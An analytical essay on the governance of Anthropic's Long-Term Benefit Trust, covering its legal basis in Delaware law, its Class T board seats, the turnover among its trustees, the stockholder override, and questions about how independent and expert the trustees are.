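# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power of stockholders to amend it

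## What the Trust is and why Anthropic created it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five outside trustees who elect a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The trustees hold no equity in the company, and their job is to keep it to its stated mission of responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. However, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

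In October 2026 the Trust had four members and one empty seat. Its chair was Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others as Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A month later Anthropic was a publicly traded company (The Irish Times, *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026), and the listing altered whose votes can change the Trust.

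### Whom directors answer to

Understanding the Trust requires knowing the ordinary rules of company law. Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code (*Directors and Officers*), a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves long-term plans. Stockholders do not run the company, but they elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

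Stockholders can also sue directors for breaching their fiduciary duties, which legally require them to put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, divides these into a duty of loyalty (act in good faith for the corporation, and do not use the position for private gain) and a duty of care (know the material facts before deciding). Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. A stockholder who only disagrees with the board's strategy will therefore get little help from a court, and will do better to vote for other directors.

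Nobody outside the company holds any of these rights. Someone harmed by a company's product may have other claims against it, but cannot vote out its directors. Scholars have long disagreed about whether directors may still pursue the interests of customers or the public. Anthropic took no side in that debate when it announced the Trust in September 2023. It argued that, whatever directors may do in theory, every mechanism that holds them to account pushes them towards the stockholders' financial interests. Many directors also receive part of their pay in shares, which gives them a further incentive to favour those interests.

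Anthropic's first departure from the default was to incorporate as a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. In *Who controls powerful AI?*, a story published by KSL, Reuters expected Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion, which would make it the most highly valued public benefit corporation in the world.

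In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes itself as "required" to strike the balance, but the law limits how this duty can be enforced. Under the same section of the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty when there is no conflict of interest. This can protect directors from paying damages, because Delaware companies may shield them from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

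Only stockholders can bring the case, and under Section 367 they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, for a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, so while the company was private, plaintiffs would have needed about $19 billion of its stock. The listing lowered the minimum to $2 million, which made the duty far easier for investors to enforce, but people who own no stock still can't sue.

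Public benefit corporations must also give their stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well they have promoted their stated benefit. Anthropic goes beyond this minimum and plans to publish its account every year. The first, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), closes with a commentary from the Trust. A reader who finds such a report unconvincing cannot act on it without owning stock.

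The public benefit form thus protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit in a given case, because investors will struggle to win a suit against them. It does not pressure other directors to do the same, or stop disappointed stockholders from electing a different board. Anthropic conceded most of this in 2023, writing that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to weigh its interest.

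### The case for a second kind of stockholder

Anthropic's argument for going further starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people who never agreed to it. Factory pollution is the textbook example. Anthropic adds the risk that banks create for the whole financial system and, as a positive example, research spending that benefits an entire industry.

According to this argument, customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company and refuse terms that leave them worse off, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer, so it cannot charge the developer for a risk or pay it for a precaution. The larger the effects on the public, the less reason there is to expect a board that answers only to stockholders to serve it well. Anthropic expects that the externalities of AI may be larger than any before. It lists national security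 risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity", along with enormous gains in health and safety.

Governments usually deal with externalities by regulating or taxing them, but Anthropic said in 2023 that AI was moving faster than the law. Its outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman similarly write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders saw AI companies as still free of the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. On this reasoning, the Trust is partly a stopgap, and binding regulation would weaken the case for it.

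The rights to elect and remove directors belong to stockholders, so Anthropic created the Trust as a stockholder with no money at stake, which the company calls "a different kind of stockholder". A director elected by the Trust has a reason to care about more than the share price, because the Trust can decline to re-elect a director who cares only about that.

I think the argument is good as far as it goes, but it establishes less than Anthropic needs.

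It shows why investors alone are poor guardians of the public's interest, but not that five trustees would be good ones. The public cannot vote the trustees out either, so whether they would do the job well depends on who they are and what they know. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

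Anthropic intended the Trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, not to serve as a second management team. It argued that most daily decisions involve no conflict between public benefit and commercial success, because safety research needs frontier models to study and revenue pays for those models. It therefore did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. Anthropic's example of the Trust's role was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by nation states, when they are tempted to reach the market first.

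This division of labour is an expectation about how trustees will behave. The Trust acts by choosing directors, and directors vote on budgets and product launches as well as on emergencies. Choosing directors is also a slow way to respond to a crisis, because the trustees' main influence comes from having picked the right people beforehand.

### How the legal pieces fit together

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve an aim. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The current Delaware statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", whether or not the purpose is charitable. Because such a trust has no beneficiaries to go to court, the statute provides for an "enforcer",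 whom the trust's terms or a court can appoint. Anthropic and its lawyers gave the Trust the same purpose as the company, so trustees and directors work to the same standard.

The Trust owns Class T stock, which nobody else holds. Delaware law lets a company's certificate of incorporation give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and Anthropic's certificate does this for Class T. Morley and colleagues described the stock's financial claim in 2023 as very small, and by the 2026 registration statement it had no economic rights. The number of shares hardly matters, because the power to elect directors belongs to the class. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a reading of the certificate on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found that the Trust held a single Class T share, down from 1,000 before an amendment that September.

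The certificate defines the Class T stock's power over Anthropic's board. The trust agreement is the contract that sets the trustees' duties and the rules for choosing them, so it determines who decides how to use that power and for what purposes.

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in a director they elected a year earlier and decide, under the trust agreement, to remove that director. The Trust votes its Class T stock to do so. The other stockholders cannot vote on this, however many shares they own, because section 141 lets only the holders of a class of stock remove that class's directors without cause. The trustees then elect a successor, who has the same duty as every other director to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit. The board, not the trustees, decides matters such as whether Anthropic should release a particular model.

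The certificate also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice doesn't let the trustees veto a plan, so if they object, they have to work through the directors they elected.

A separate administrative trustee, a trust institution in Delaware, has narrow formal powers that keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law. It has no part in choosing directors.

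For most of the time this arrangement has existed, outsiders could read only one of its two documents. The certificate is a public filing, but loops noted in early October 2026 that the trust agreement was still private. This mattered because loops found no stockholder override in the certificate and had to infer that it must be in the trust agreement, whereas Morley and colleagues had written in 2023 of a single set of amendment procedures that ran through both documents.

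### From committee to Trust

In 2021, soon after its founding, Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its Series A (a young company's first large sale of stock to investors). Those investors bought in with some form of the arrangement already in writing. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it in the meantime.

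Outside lawyers did much of that work: John Morley of Yale Law School, David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. They helped Anthropic's leaders draft the structure and then "red team" it, which means attacking it to find weak points. Over the same period, the board spent a year searching for and interviewing the first trustees.

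The Trust gained its legal powers in 2023, at the close of the Series C funding round, when Anthropic amended its certificate to create the Class T stock. Anthropic gave the Trust board seats in stages, on the theory that a young company works best with few parties to consult and that outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow. At the same time, Anthropic created a new board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill, so that their views would be directly represented.

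Anthropic described all this publicly in September 2023 and introduced the first five trustees. Shah was already the chair, and the others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Paul Christiano of the AI safety organization Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Only Shah was still serving three years later. Morley, Berger and Simmerman published their own explanation in October 2023. The history therefore comes from the company and the lawyers it hired, which makes it good evidence of what they said they wanted but weaker evidence of what investors asked for in return, or which stronger versions the drafters considered and dropped.

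### A commitment that stockholders can revise

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not ready to hold it out as an example for others. It wanted the structure to be "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high", but it also thought that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. The drafters therefore had a problem, because a check on the company that investors can easily dissolve is likely to fail just when safety becomes expensive, but if nobody can alter it, design mistakes and the damage from trustees who use their power badly are permanent.

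Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It added the stockholder override, which it calls a "failsafe", for cases where the trustees refuse. The override requires a supermajority, a share of votes well above half, and that share rose as the Trust gained board seats. Anthropic reasoned that over time it would have more experience and less need to adjust the Trust, while the stakes would be higher.

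Anthropic presents the override as a way to repair the Trust, which is an experiment and may need fixing. The company's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, add that it is a failsafe against the trustees' own actions and "safeguards the interests of stockholders". If the override were only for repairs, it could expire once the design had been shown to work, but to protect investors it would have to last as long as they own stock. Anthropic made the override harder to use over time, which fits the first purpose, but did not let it expire, which fits the second.

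Under either explanation, stockholders got the power to undo the Trust, which was meant to counterbalance their financial interests. How much that weakens the Trust depends on which stockholders can assemble the votes, and this has changed. After reading the 2026 registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees.

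## How many directors the Trust elects, and how it has used that power

The Trust's main power, which a stockholder override could take away, is to elect and remove certain members of Anthropic's board. In the registration statement, Anthropic calls these members the Class T directors and describes them as a majority of the board's "authorized members". The Class T stock carries no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

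The trustees therefore cannot vote on budgets or model releases, or veto the board's decisions. Anthropic has sometimes described the role more broadly. When Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the Trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders. That July, in *Ben Bernanke appointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

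The January wording is closer to the Trust's legal powers. The Trust can check how Anthropic develops AI only through the directors, who can replace the chief executive or reject his plans. According to Kahn, the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those that concern AI's risks and its impact on society. The leaders can ignore this advice, though they have some reason to listen to the people who choose most of the board.

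A board majority still has considerable power. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum can act for the whole board, so four directors out of seven could dismiss the chief executive or reject a merger. loops adds that a simple majority could issue new shares, up to the number the certificate authorises. But directors can vote only on matters brought to the board. If executives treated a model release as routine and didn't bring it to the board, the Class T directors would have to find out about it and call for a vote.

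### The phase-in

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described a board of five, on which the Trust would elect one director, then two, then three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic promised that the Trust would in any event elect a majority within four years.

An early version of the certificate set the date of the last step, the "Final Phase-In Date", as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. The 2027 date falls four years after the Series C round, so it was the publicly promised deadline, but fast fundraising could give the Trust its majority years earlier.

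Tying the Trust's power to fundraising fits Anthropic's theory that outside checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow, because money is a rough guide to how large a developer's models can become. However, the eight months ran from the board's own determination, so directors the Trust had not elected had some influence over when the Trust's majority would begin. They had little room to delay the date, since a company knows how much money it has raised.

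The dates of the steps are easier to bound than to fix exactly. The Trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023. It must have been entitled to a second seat by May 2025, when it elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, more than twice the $6 billion target for the third seat. If the board recorded this promptly, the eight months ended no later than July 2025. This is an estimate, because the certificate may not count all of that money towards the target.

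By the summer of 2025, though, the board had no free seat for a third Class T director. Its five members were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected; and the Trust's two choices, Hastings and Jay Kreps, who headed the data software company Confluent. By April 2026 the board had grown to seven members.

Three directors are no longer a majority on a board of seven, so the Trust's entitlement rose to four. If it had stayed at three, Anthropic could have diluted the Trust's power by adding seats. The registration statement describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board, whatever its size, so adding seats can't dilute that power unless someone changes the certificate.

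### Entitlement and use

The table compares how many directors the Trust could elect with how many it had in office. The exact dates for 2026 come from Kingston, a professor of business ethics who worked out the sequence on an online forum.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Class T directors in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Planned date of the first election | 1 of 5 | 0 |
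| May 2024 | Anthropic announces Jay Kreps | At least 1 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | At least 2 of 5 | 2 |
| July 2025 | Latest likely date for the final step (estimate) | A majority | 2 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins, probably as the Trust's choice | A majority | 3 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps steps down | 4 of 7 | 3 |
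| 7 October 2026 | Kreps's seat is still empty | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The Trust had no director in office for about eight months after the planned date of its first election. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman (2024) asked "Why the delay?" and how the Trust had selected Kreps. He had obtained the certificate from Delaware, but it contained no answer to either question.

Anthropic has published reasons for making the phase-in slow, but they don't explain why the Trust fell behind schedule. The delay may have been innocent, since the board had taken a year to find the first trustees, who then had to find a director themselves. Eight months is not an unusual time for that search, but it meant that the Trust started with no one on the board.

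The wait for a majority was probably longer. On the estimate above, the Trust could have elected most of the board by July 2025 at the latest, but it did not have a majority in office until April 2026, at least nine months later. That was still thirteen months before the 2027 backstop, so Anthropic kept its public promise early but probably fell behind the faster schedule in its certificate.

The majority then lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down. loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest. Kingston asked whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board as promised, answered "Kinda", and pointed out that Anthropic's standing description of the Trust still described its majority in the future tense.

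Outsiders had to work out which directors the Trust had elected. Anthropic said that the Trust had chosen Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan when it announced them, but did not say this when it announced Liddell. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". The board had seven members, so a majority was at least four and had to include someone whom Anthropic had not identified as the Trust's choice. Kingston first thought the fourth director was Liddell, but after a suggestion from Stein-Perlman thought it was more likely Daniela Amodei.

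loops later settled on Liddell by a process of elimination. Holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock (the kind that investors in private companies usually buy) elected Razavi, which left four for the Trust. This is the more natural reading, and it's also the better one for the Trust. Daniela Amodei is a co-founder and runs the company alongside her brother, so a majority that depended on her vote would hardly have been independent of management.

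The four people the Trust seems to have chosen have all held senior posts at large companies. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and later a White House deputy chief of staff. Narasimhan, a physician, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries.

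None of the four made a career in AI safety. In a comment that Kingston quotes, Stein-Perlman worried about a Trust that had lost its own AI safety experts and was putting people from other fields on the board. The trustees' choices do have some advantages. Experienced executives know how to question a chief executive, and Narasimhan has spent years working under regulators who can block the sale of a product. But such directors are less able than AI safety experts to judge whether a new model was tested well, so they will often have to rely on Anthropic's staff, whose work they are supposed to oversee.

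### A board of three against three

Six directors remained after Kreps left. On loops's reading, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan held Class T seats, and Dario and Daniela Amodei and Razavi held the other three.

Suppose management had wanted to release a model that summer, and the Class T directors had wanted to wait for more safety tests. With all seven seats filled, and each group voting together, the Class T directors would have won four to three. With one of their seats empty, the vote would have tied three to three. As loops explains, the chief executive could break a tie under the certificate in force before the listing. (Section 141 of the Delaware Code lets a certificate give one director more voting power than the others.) Dario Amodei would therefore have had a second vote, and the release would have gone ahead four to three.

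A single vacancy was therefore enough to turn a Trust victory into a defeat. Without the tie-break, the board would have deadlocked, and neither side could have passed a resolution.

The chief executive could use the extra vote only if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably have been a conflict. Even without the extra vote, Amodei could have kept his job by casting his ordinary vote against dismissal, because a motion needs a majority to pass and the board would have split three to three. The three Class T directors could have removed him only if he had stayed out of the meeting or if they had persuaded one of the other directors.

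The example assumes that directors vote according to who elected them. Boards often decide by consensus, and Anthropic's directors may never have split this way. Razavi might side with the Class T directors on a question of safety, or Hastings with management. But Anthropic justified the Trust by pointing to the rare decisions in which profit and public benefit conflict, and directors are most likely to split on those decisions.

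The seat was vacant while Anthropic was preparing a listing that would alter whose votes can change the Trust. Kahn reports that Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June 2026. The company then amended its certificate in September. Under Delaware law, a board must normally approve such an amendment before stockholders vote on it. During this period, the Trust had elected three of the six directors in office, when it could have elected four of seven. This does not show that any vote was close or that a fourth Class T director would have opposed anything.

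The trustees were responsible for electing a successor, and loops urged them to do so soon. The seat was still empty on 7 October, and it is unclear whether they filled it before the listing in November. The cover of the registration statement, which Anthropic filed on 26 October, does not settle this, because it refers to a majority of the "authorized members", which means a majority of seats, whether or not all of them are filled. Since the listing, a board committee has been able to contest some of the Trust's choices.

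For a time, even four Class T directors could not have approved every decision on their own. By March 2025, the certificate let a separate investors' rights agreement set stricter conditions for a list of decisions. Those decisions needed the approval of either the director whom the preferred stockholders elected, presumably Razavi, or at least 61% of the directors then in office.

Three directors out of five are 60%, and four out of seven are about 57%. On either board, the Class T directors would have needed one more vote, from a director the Trust had not elected, to pass a decision that required 61%. They could still have blocked such a decision by themselves, because they would have been a majority of the board.

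How much this mattered depends on which decisions were on the list, and the agreement was private. The limit would have been minor if the list covered only technical financing matters, but a majority would have been much less useful if the list included dismissing the chief executive. According to loops, the clause was no longer in the certificate after the September 2026 amendment, though the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

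### Notice without consent

Anthropic calls the clauses that entitle the Trust to advance notice "protective provisions". In venture capital, where the term comes from, it usually refers to a list of actions a company may not take without its investors' consent. The Trust's provisions are much weaker, because they only require Anthropic to give notice.

Waiting could make the trustees' power over the board less useful with both of the triggers loops mentions, the transfer of a capable model and the transfer of most of the shares. Once another organisation has a copy of a model, Anthropic's directors may be unable to control how that organisation uses it. A buyer of most of the shares might gain enough votes to start changing the Trust itself.

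An early version of the certificate set the notice period for share transfers at five calendar days, and applied it only to stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. An investor who bought 30% would not trigger the notice requirement, although a stake that large could make it much easier to assemble a supermajority against the trustees.

Five days is also very little time. The trustees could take their objections to the Class T directors, who could then ask for a board meeting and vote against the plan. If those directors disagreed with the trustees, the Trust could try to replace them. The sole holder of a class of stock can usually act by written consent, so removal could be quick, but finding a replacement takes longer. The Trust elected its first director about eight months late, and Kreps's seat was still empty more than four months after he left it. If the trustees removed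 directors before finding successors, their side would have fewer votes just before the decision.

Under a right of consent, Anthropic would have to persuade the trustees before it acted, and a trustee who was unsure could wait. With notice, Anthropic can go ahead unless someone stops it in time, so a plan is more likely to proceed if the trustees hesitate. Anthropic had a reason to prefer notice, since a veto would have involved the trustees in management decisions that it wanted to leave to the board. It could still have left most of those decisions to the board by requiring consent only for the few actions that are hardest to reverse.

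According to Morley and colleagues, an agreement with Anthropic also lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This right covers far more than the notice provisions, but the trustees have to know what to ask for.

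### What a Class T director owes the Trust

A Class T director does not have to follow the trustees' instructions. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, whichever class of stock elected them. If the trustees told a director to vote to halt a training run, but the director concluded after careful study that halting it would strike the wrong balance between profit, the people affected and the public benefit, the director would have a duty to vote against the halt.

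Anthropic wrote in 2023 that most of the board would ultimately have "accountability to the Trust as well as to stockholders". This accountability comes from elections and the threat of removal.

The trustees are much less able to go to court. In October 2026 the Trust, which is responsible for protecting Anthropic's mission, held one share with no economic rights. That was far below the minimum holding needed to sue over the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Since the listing, an investor with $2 million of ordinary stock has been able to bring such a suit.

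The threat of removal may also have little effect on the kind of people the Trust has elected. Hastings and Narasimhan had long careers before they joined Anthropic's board and do not depend on it for their standing, which makes them harder for both management and the trustees to pressure. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, but does not describe the directors they elect that way.

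The trustees may not have been entirely free in choosing directors either. loops found signs in the certificate that the Trust was a party to a private "Voting Agreement", and noted that this might oblige it to elect directors in certain ways. Such agreements are common in companies with venture investors, who use them to promise to vote for one another's candidates. The Trust's agreement may have contained no such obligation, but in early October 2026 outsiders could not read it to check.

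The trustees' power to remove directors remains untested in public. Kreps, the one Class T director known to have left, announced his own departure.

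## How trustees are chosen, replaced and kept independent

Trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors, so anyone who could choose the trustees would have strong indirect influence over the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees and then left them to pick their successors.

Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees after a year-long search. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, the directors wanted thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits and where the technology was heading. The board was choosing the people meant to watch it, and the Trust had not yet elected any directors. With no trustees in place to vote, someone else had to appoint the first ones, but Anthropic could have asked an outside panel to do it.

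Sitting trustees now fill empty seats by voting among themselves. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way the directors of a nonprofit hospital replace one another. This method keeps investors and executives from putting their own candidates on the Trust, but it also means outsiders can do little about a bad choice short of a lawsuit or a stockholder override.

When a trustee resigns, the remaining trustees elect a successor. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and consider their views, but the trustees do not need their agreement. The new trustee serves for one year, and the trustees then decide whether to renew the term.

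Morley and colleagues say the short term is meant to make trustees re-evaluate one another often. It lets them drop a colleague who never turns up, without having to prove misconduct. However, it also makes a dissenter easier to remove, since on a Trust with three members, two could presumably decline to reappoint the third. Institutions that want their members to withstand pressure often give them long terms. Federal Reserve governors, for example, serve terms of up to 14 years.

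The consultation duty may also give management more influence than it appears to, because trustees serve annual terms. Morley and colleagues write that the duty covers "appointments of Trustees". If that includes reappointments, the chief executive can comment on every trustee every year.

### Nine trustees in three years

By late October 2026 nine people had served on the Trust, and five of them had left.

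| Trustee | Position when appointed | Announced | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute, a government body |
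| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | September 2023 | Probably January 2026 | Unclear |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | January 2026 | Unclear |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
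| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Chris Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | |

The LessWrong forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is the source for the details of Matheny's and Christiano's departures. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, it published farewell statements from departing trustees, including Robinson. Bahl was almost certainly also leaving, because Shah and Fontaine stayed on and the other two founding trustees had left long before.

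Although the Trust has five seats, it had at least one vacancy at all times from December 2023 to late October 2026. It had only three members for about fourteen months from April 2024, for about six months from January 2026, and again from August to October 2026. All four of the directors it seems to have elected arrived during the first two of these periods. (Christiano may still have had a part in choosing Jay Kreps, whom Anthropic announced a month after Christiano left.)

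Each trustee's independence matters more because there are so few trustees. If the Trust decides by majority, two of them could have chosen a director of one of the world's most valuable companies.

### Quorum, vacancies and removal

In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers publicly explained how many trustees must take part in a vote, how soon they must fill a vacancy, whether they can remove a colleague mid-term, or when a conflict of interest requires a trustee to step aside. Such rules belong in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its registration papers in October 2026. A few days earlier, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed (published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026), so trustees had until then joined and left under rules the public could not read.

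The trustees' actions under those rules still help narrow down what the rules could have been. Three trustees must have been enough to elect a director, because the Trust had only three members when it elected Hastings in May 2025. Any deadline for filling vacancies must have been long or unenforced, because the first replacement, Fontaine, arrived eighteen months after Matheny left.

Less can be inferred about removal. No trustee is publicly known to have lost a seat against their will, but with one-year terms, outsiders might not be able to tell. The other trustees could wait a few months and decline to renew someone's term. There is no particular reason to think this happened to Bahl or Robinson, who had each served more than two years.

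Matheny left the Trust to avoid conflicts of interest that might arise from RAND's policy work, which suggests that the early Trust, or at least Matheny himself, had a strict standard. But the trustees later elected the heads of two other policy institutes, Fontaine and Cuéllar, who made up a majority of the three-member Trust from January to July 2026. RAND's work may have overlapped with Anthropic's interests more than their institutes' work did. The trustees may also have relaxed their standard after struggling to fill seats.

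These are only limits on what the rules could have been, and the wording of the agreement takes precedence over any of them.

### The change in expertise

Mowshowitz complains that the Trust isn't an AI safety body, largely because of who sits on it. Stein-Perlman also worried about its loss of safety experts. In its registration statement, Anthropic still describes trustees "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", the four fields it listed in 2023. The Trust had four trustees when Anthropic filed that description. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise, but none of the four has made a career in AI safety.

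The critics are right about the present membership, but the Trust lost its specialists before the appointments of 2025 and 2026. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano worked mainly on AI safety research. Matheny had spent years on the risks of new technologies in and around the US government. Both had left by April 2024, seven months after Anthropic introduced them, and the Trust has had no specialist since. The later appointments mostly replaced people who ran charities with senior figures from government, security and economics.

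The Trust may have lost more when Bahl and Robinson left than their job titles suggest. Robinson's organisation housed several projects of the effective altruism movement, and many of the movement's members worried about catastrophic risks from AI well before most governments did. A trustee from that background could press concerns about those risks without being a researcher.

Anthropic has justified each appointment by citing an effect of AI that the new trustee understands. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, it wrote that advanced AI increasingly affected national security, and Shah expected Fontaine's experience to help guide the company through AI's effects on global security. For Cuéllar, Anthropic cited governments' rapid adoption of AI. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Daniela Amodei said that AI may have larger economic effects than any other technology in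 modern history, and that Bernanke would help the company better anticipate AI's effects on workers.

Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap in technical knowledge. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Kahn reports that Stubbs has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when models can give different answers to the same question. Amodei praised his record of following evidence against the prevailing view in his field. That habit could make him good at questioning the company's safety claims, though he would have to learn a new subject to do it.

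A better argument for the new membership than the ones Anthropic has given is that it suits the trustees' job, which is to choose directors, not to test models or write safety policies. Choosing directors requires judging character and knowing how people behave under pressure. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has seen how executives and regulators act when a risk they had played down turns out to be real. Few AI safety researchers have comparable experience.

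However, the trustees still have to recognise which board candidates understand the danger. Four trustees without a specialist among them would find it hard to tell a candidate who could judge safety tests from one who merely sounded well informed. The Class T directors do not seem to include a specialist either. The Trust had a free seat, and appointing a specialist as the fifth trustee would make this judgement much easier.

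### Money and management's influence

The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the Trust has the hard job of acting against the interests of people with enormous incentives. To do it, a trustee should have no financial stake in the company, not owe the seat to management, and not be hoping for a later reward from Anthropic.

Anthropic's strictest rules on trustees' independence concern money. The trustees hold no equity, and *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that they take no share of profits and are paid only for their time. The Class T stock has no economic rights and so pays no dividends, so the trustees' pay presumably comes from Anthropic. This pay gives them some reason to want to keep their seats but no reason to want a higher share price. A few thousand dollars a year would be trivial to any of the trustees,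 but several hundred thousand might make some of them reluctant to upset the colleagues who renew their terms.

A ban on personal shareholdings doesn't cover benefits to a trustee's employer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which will, among other things, donate to philanthropic organisations. Those shares would have been worth about $48 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Shah runs a health charity and Fontaine runs a think tank, and both kinds of organisation depend largely on grants. Kahn describes the fund as separate from the Trust and reports no plan to give money to either organisation. But a grant from the fund could matter far more to a trustee than a modest shareholding, so the trustees need a clear rule barring such grants to their own institutions.

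Management is consulted on who serves as a trustee but has no vote. Its informal influence may be stronger than this formal role. Trustees rely on the company's leaders for information and would have to work with both the chief executive and any new trustee, so they may prefer not to elect someone he opposes. No such election is publicly known. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, spoke warmly of both Bernanke and Stubbs when they joined, but a president would be expected to do so in a press release, so we can infer little from her praise about who first proposed them.

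The consultation is also partly circular, because the trustees elect most of the directors and must then consult the directors about new trustees. Class T directors know the company from the inside and can warn the trustees about a weak candidate. But nobody in the process represents the public, which the Trust is meant to protect.

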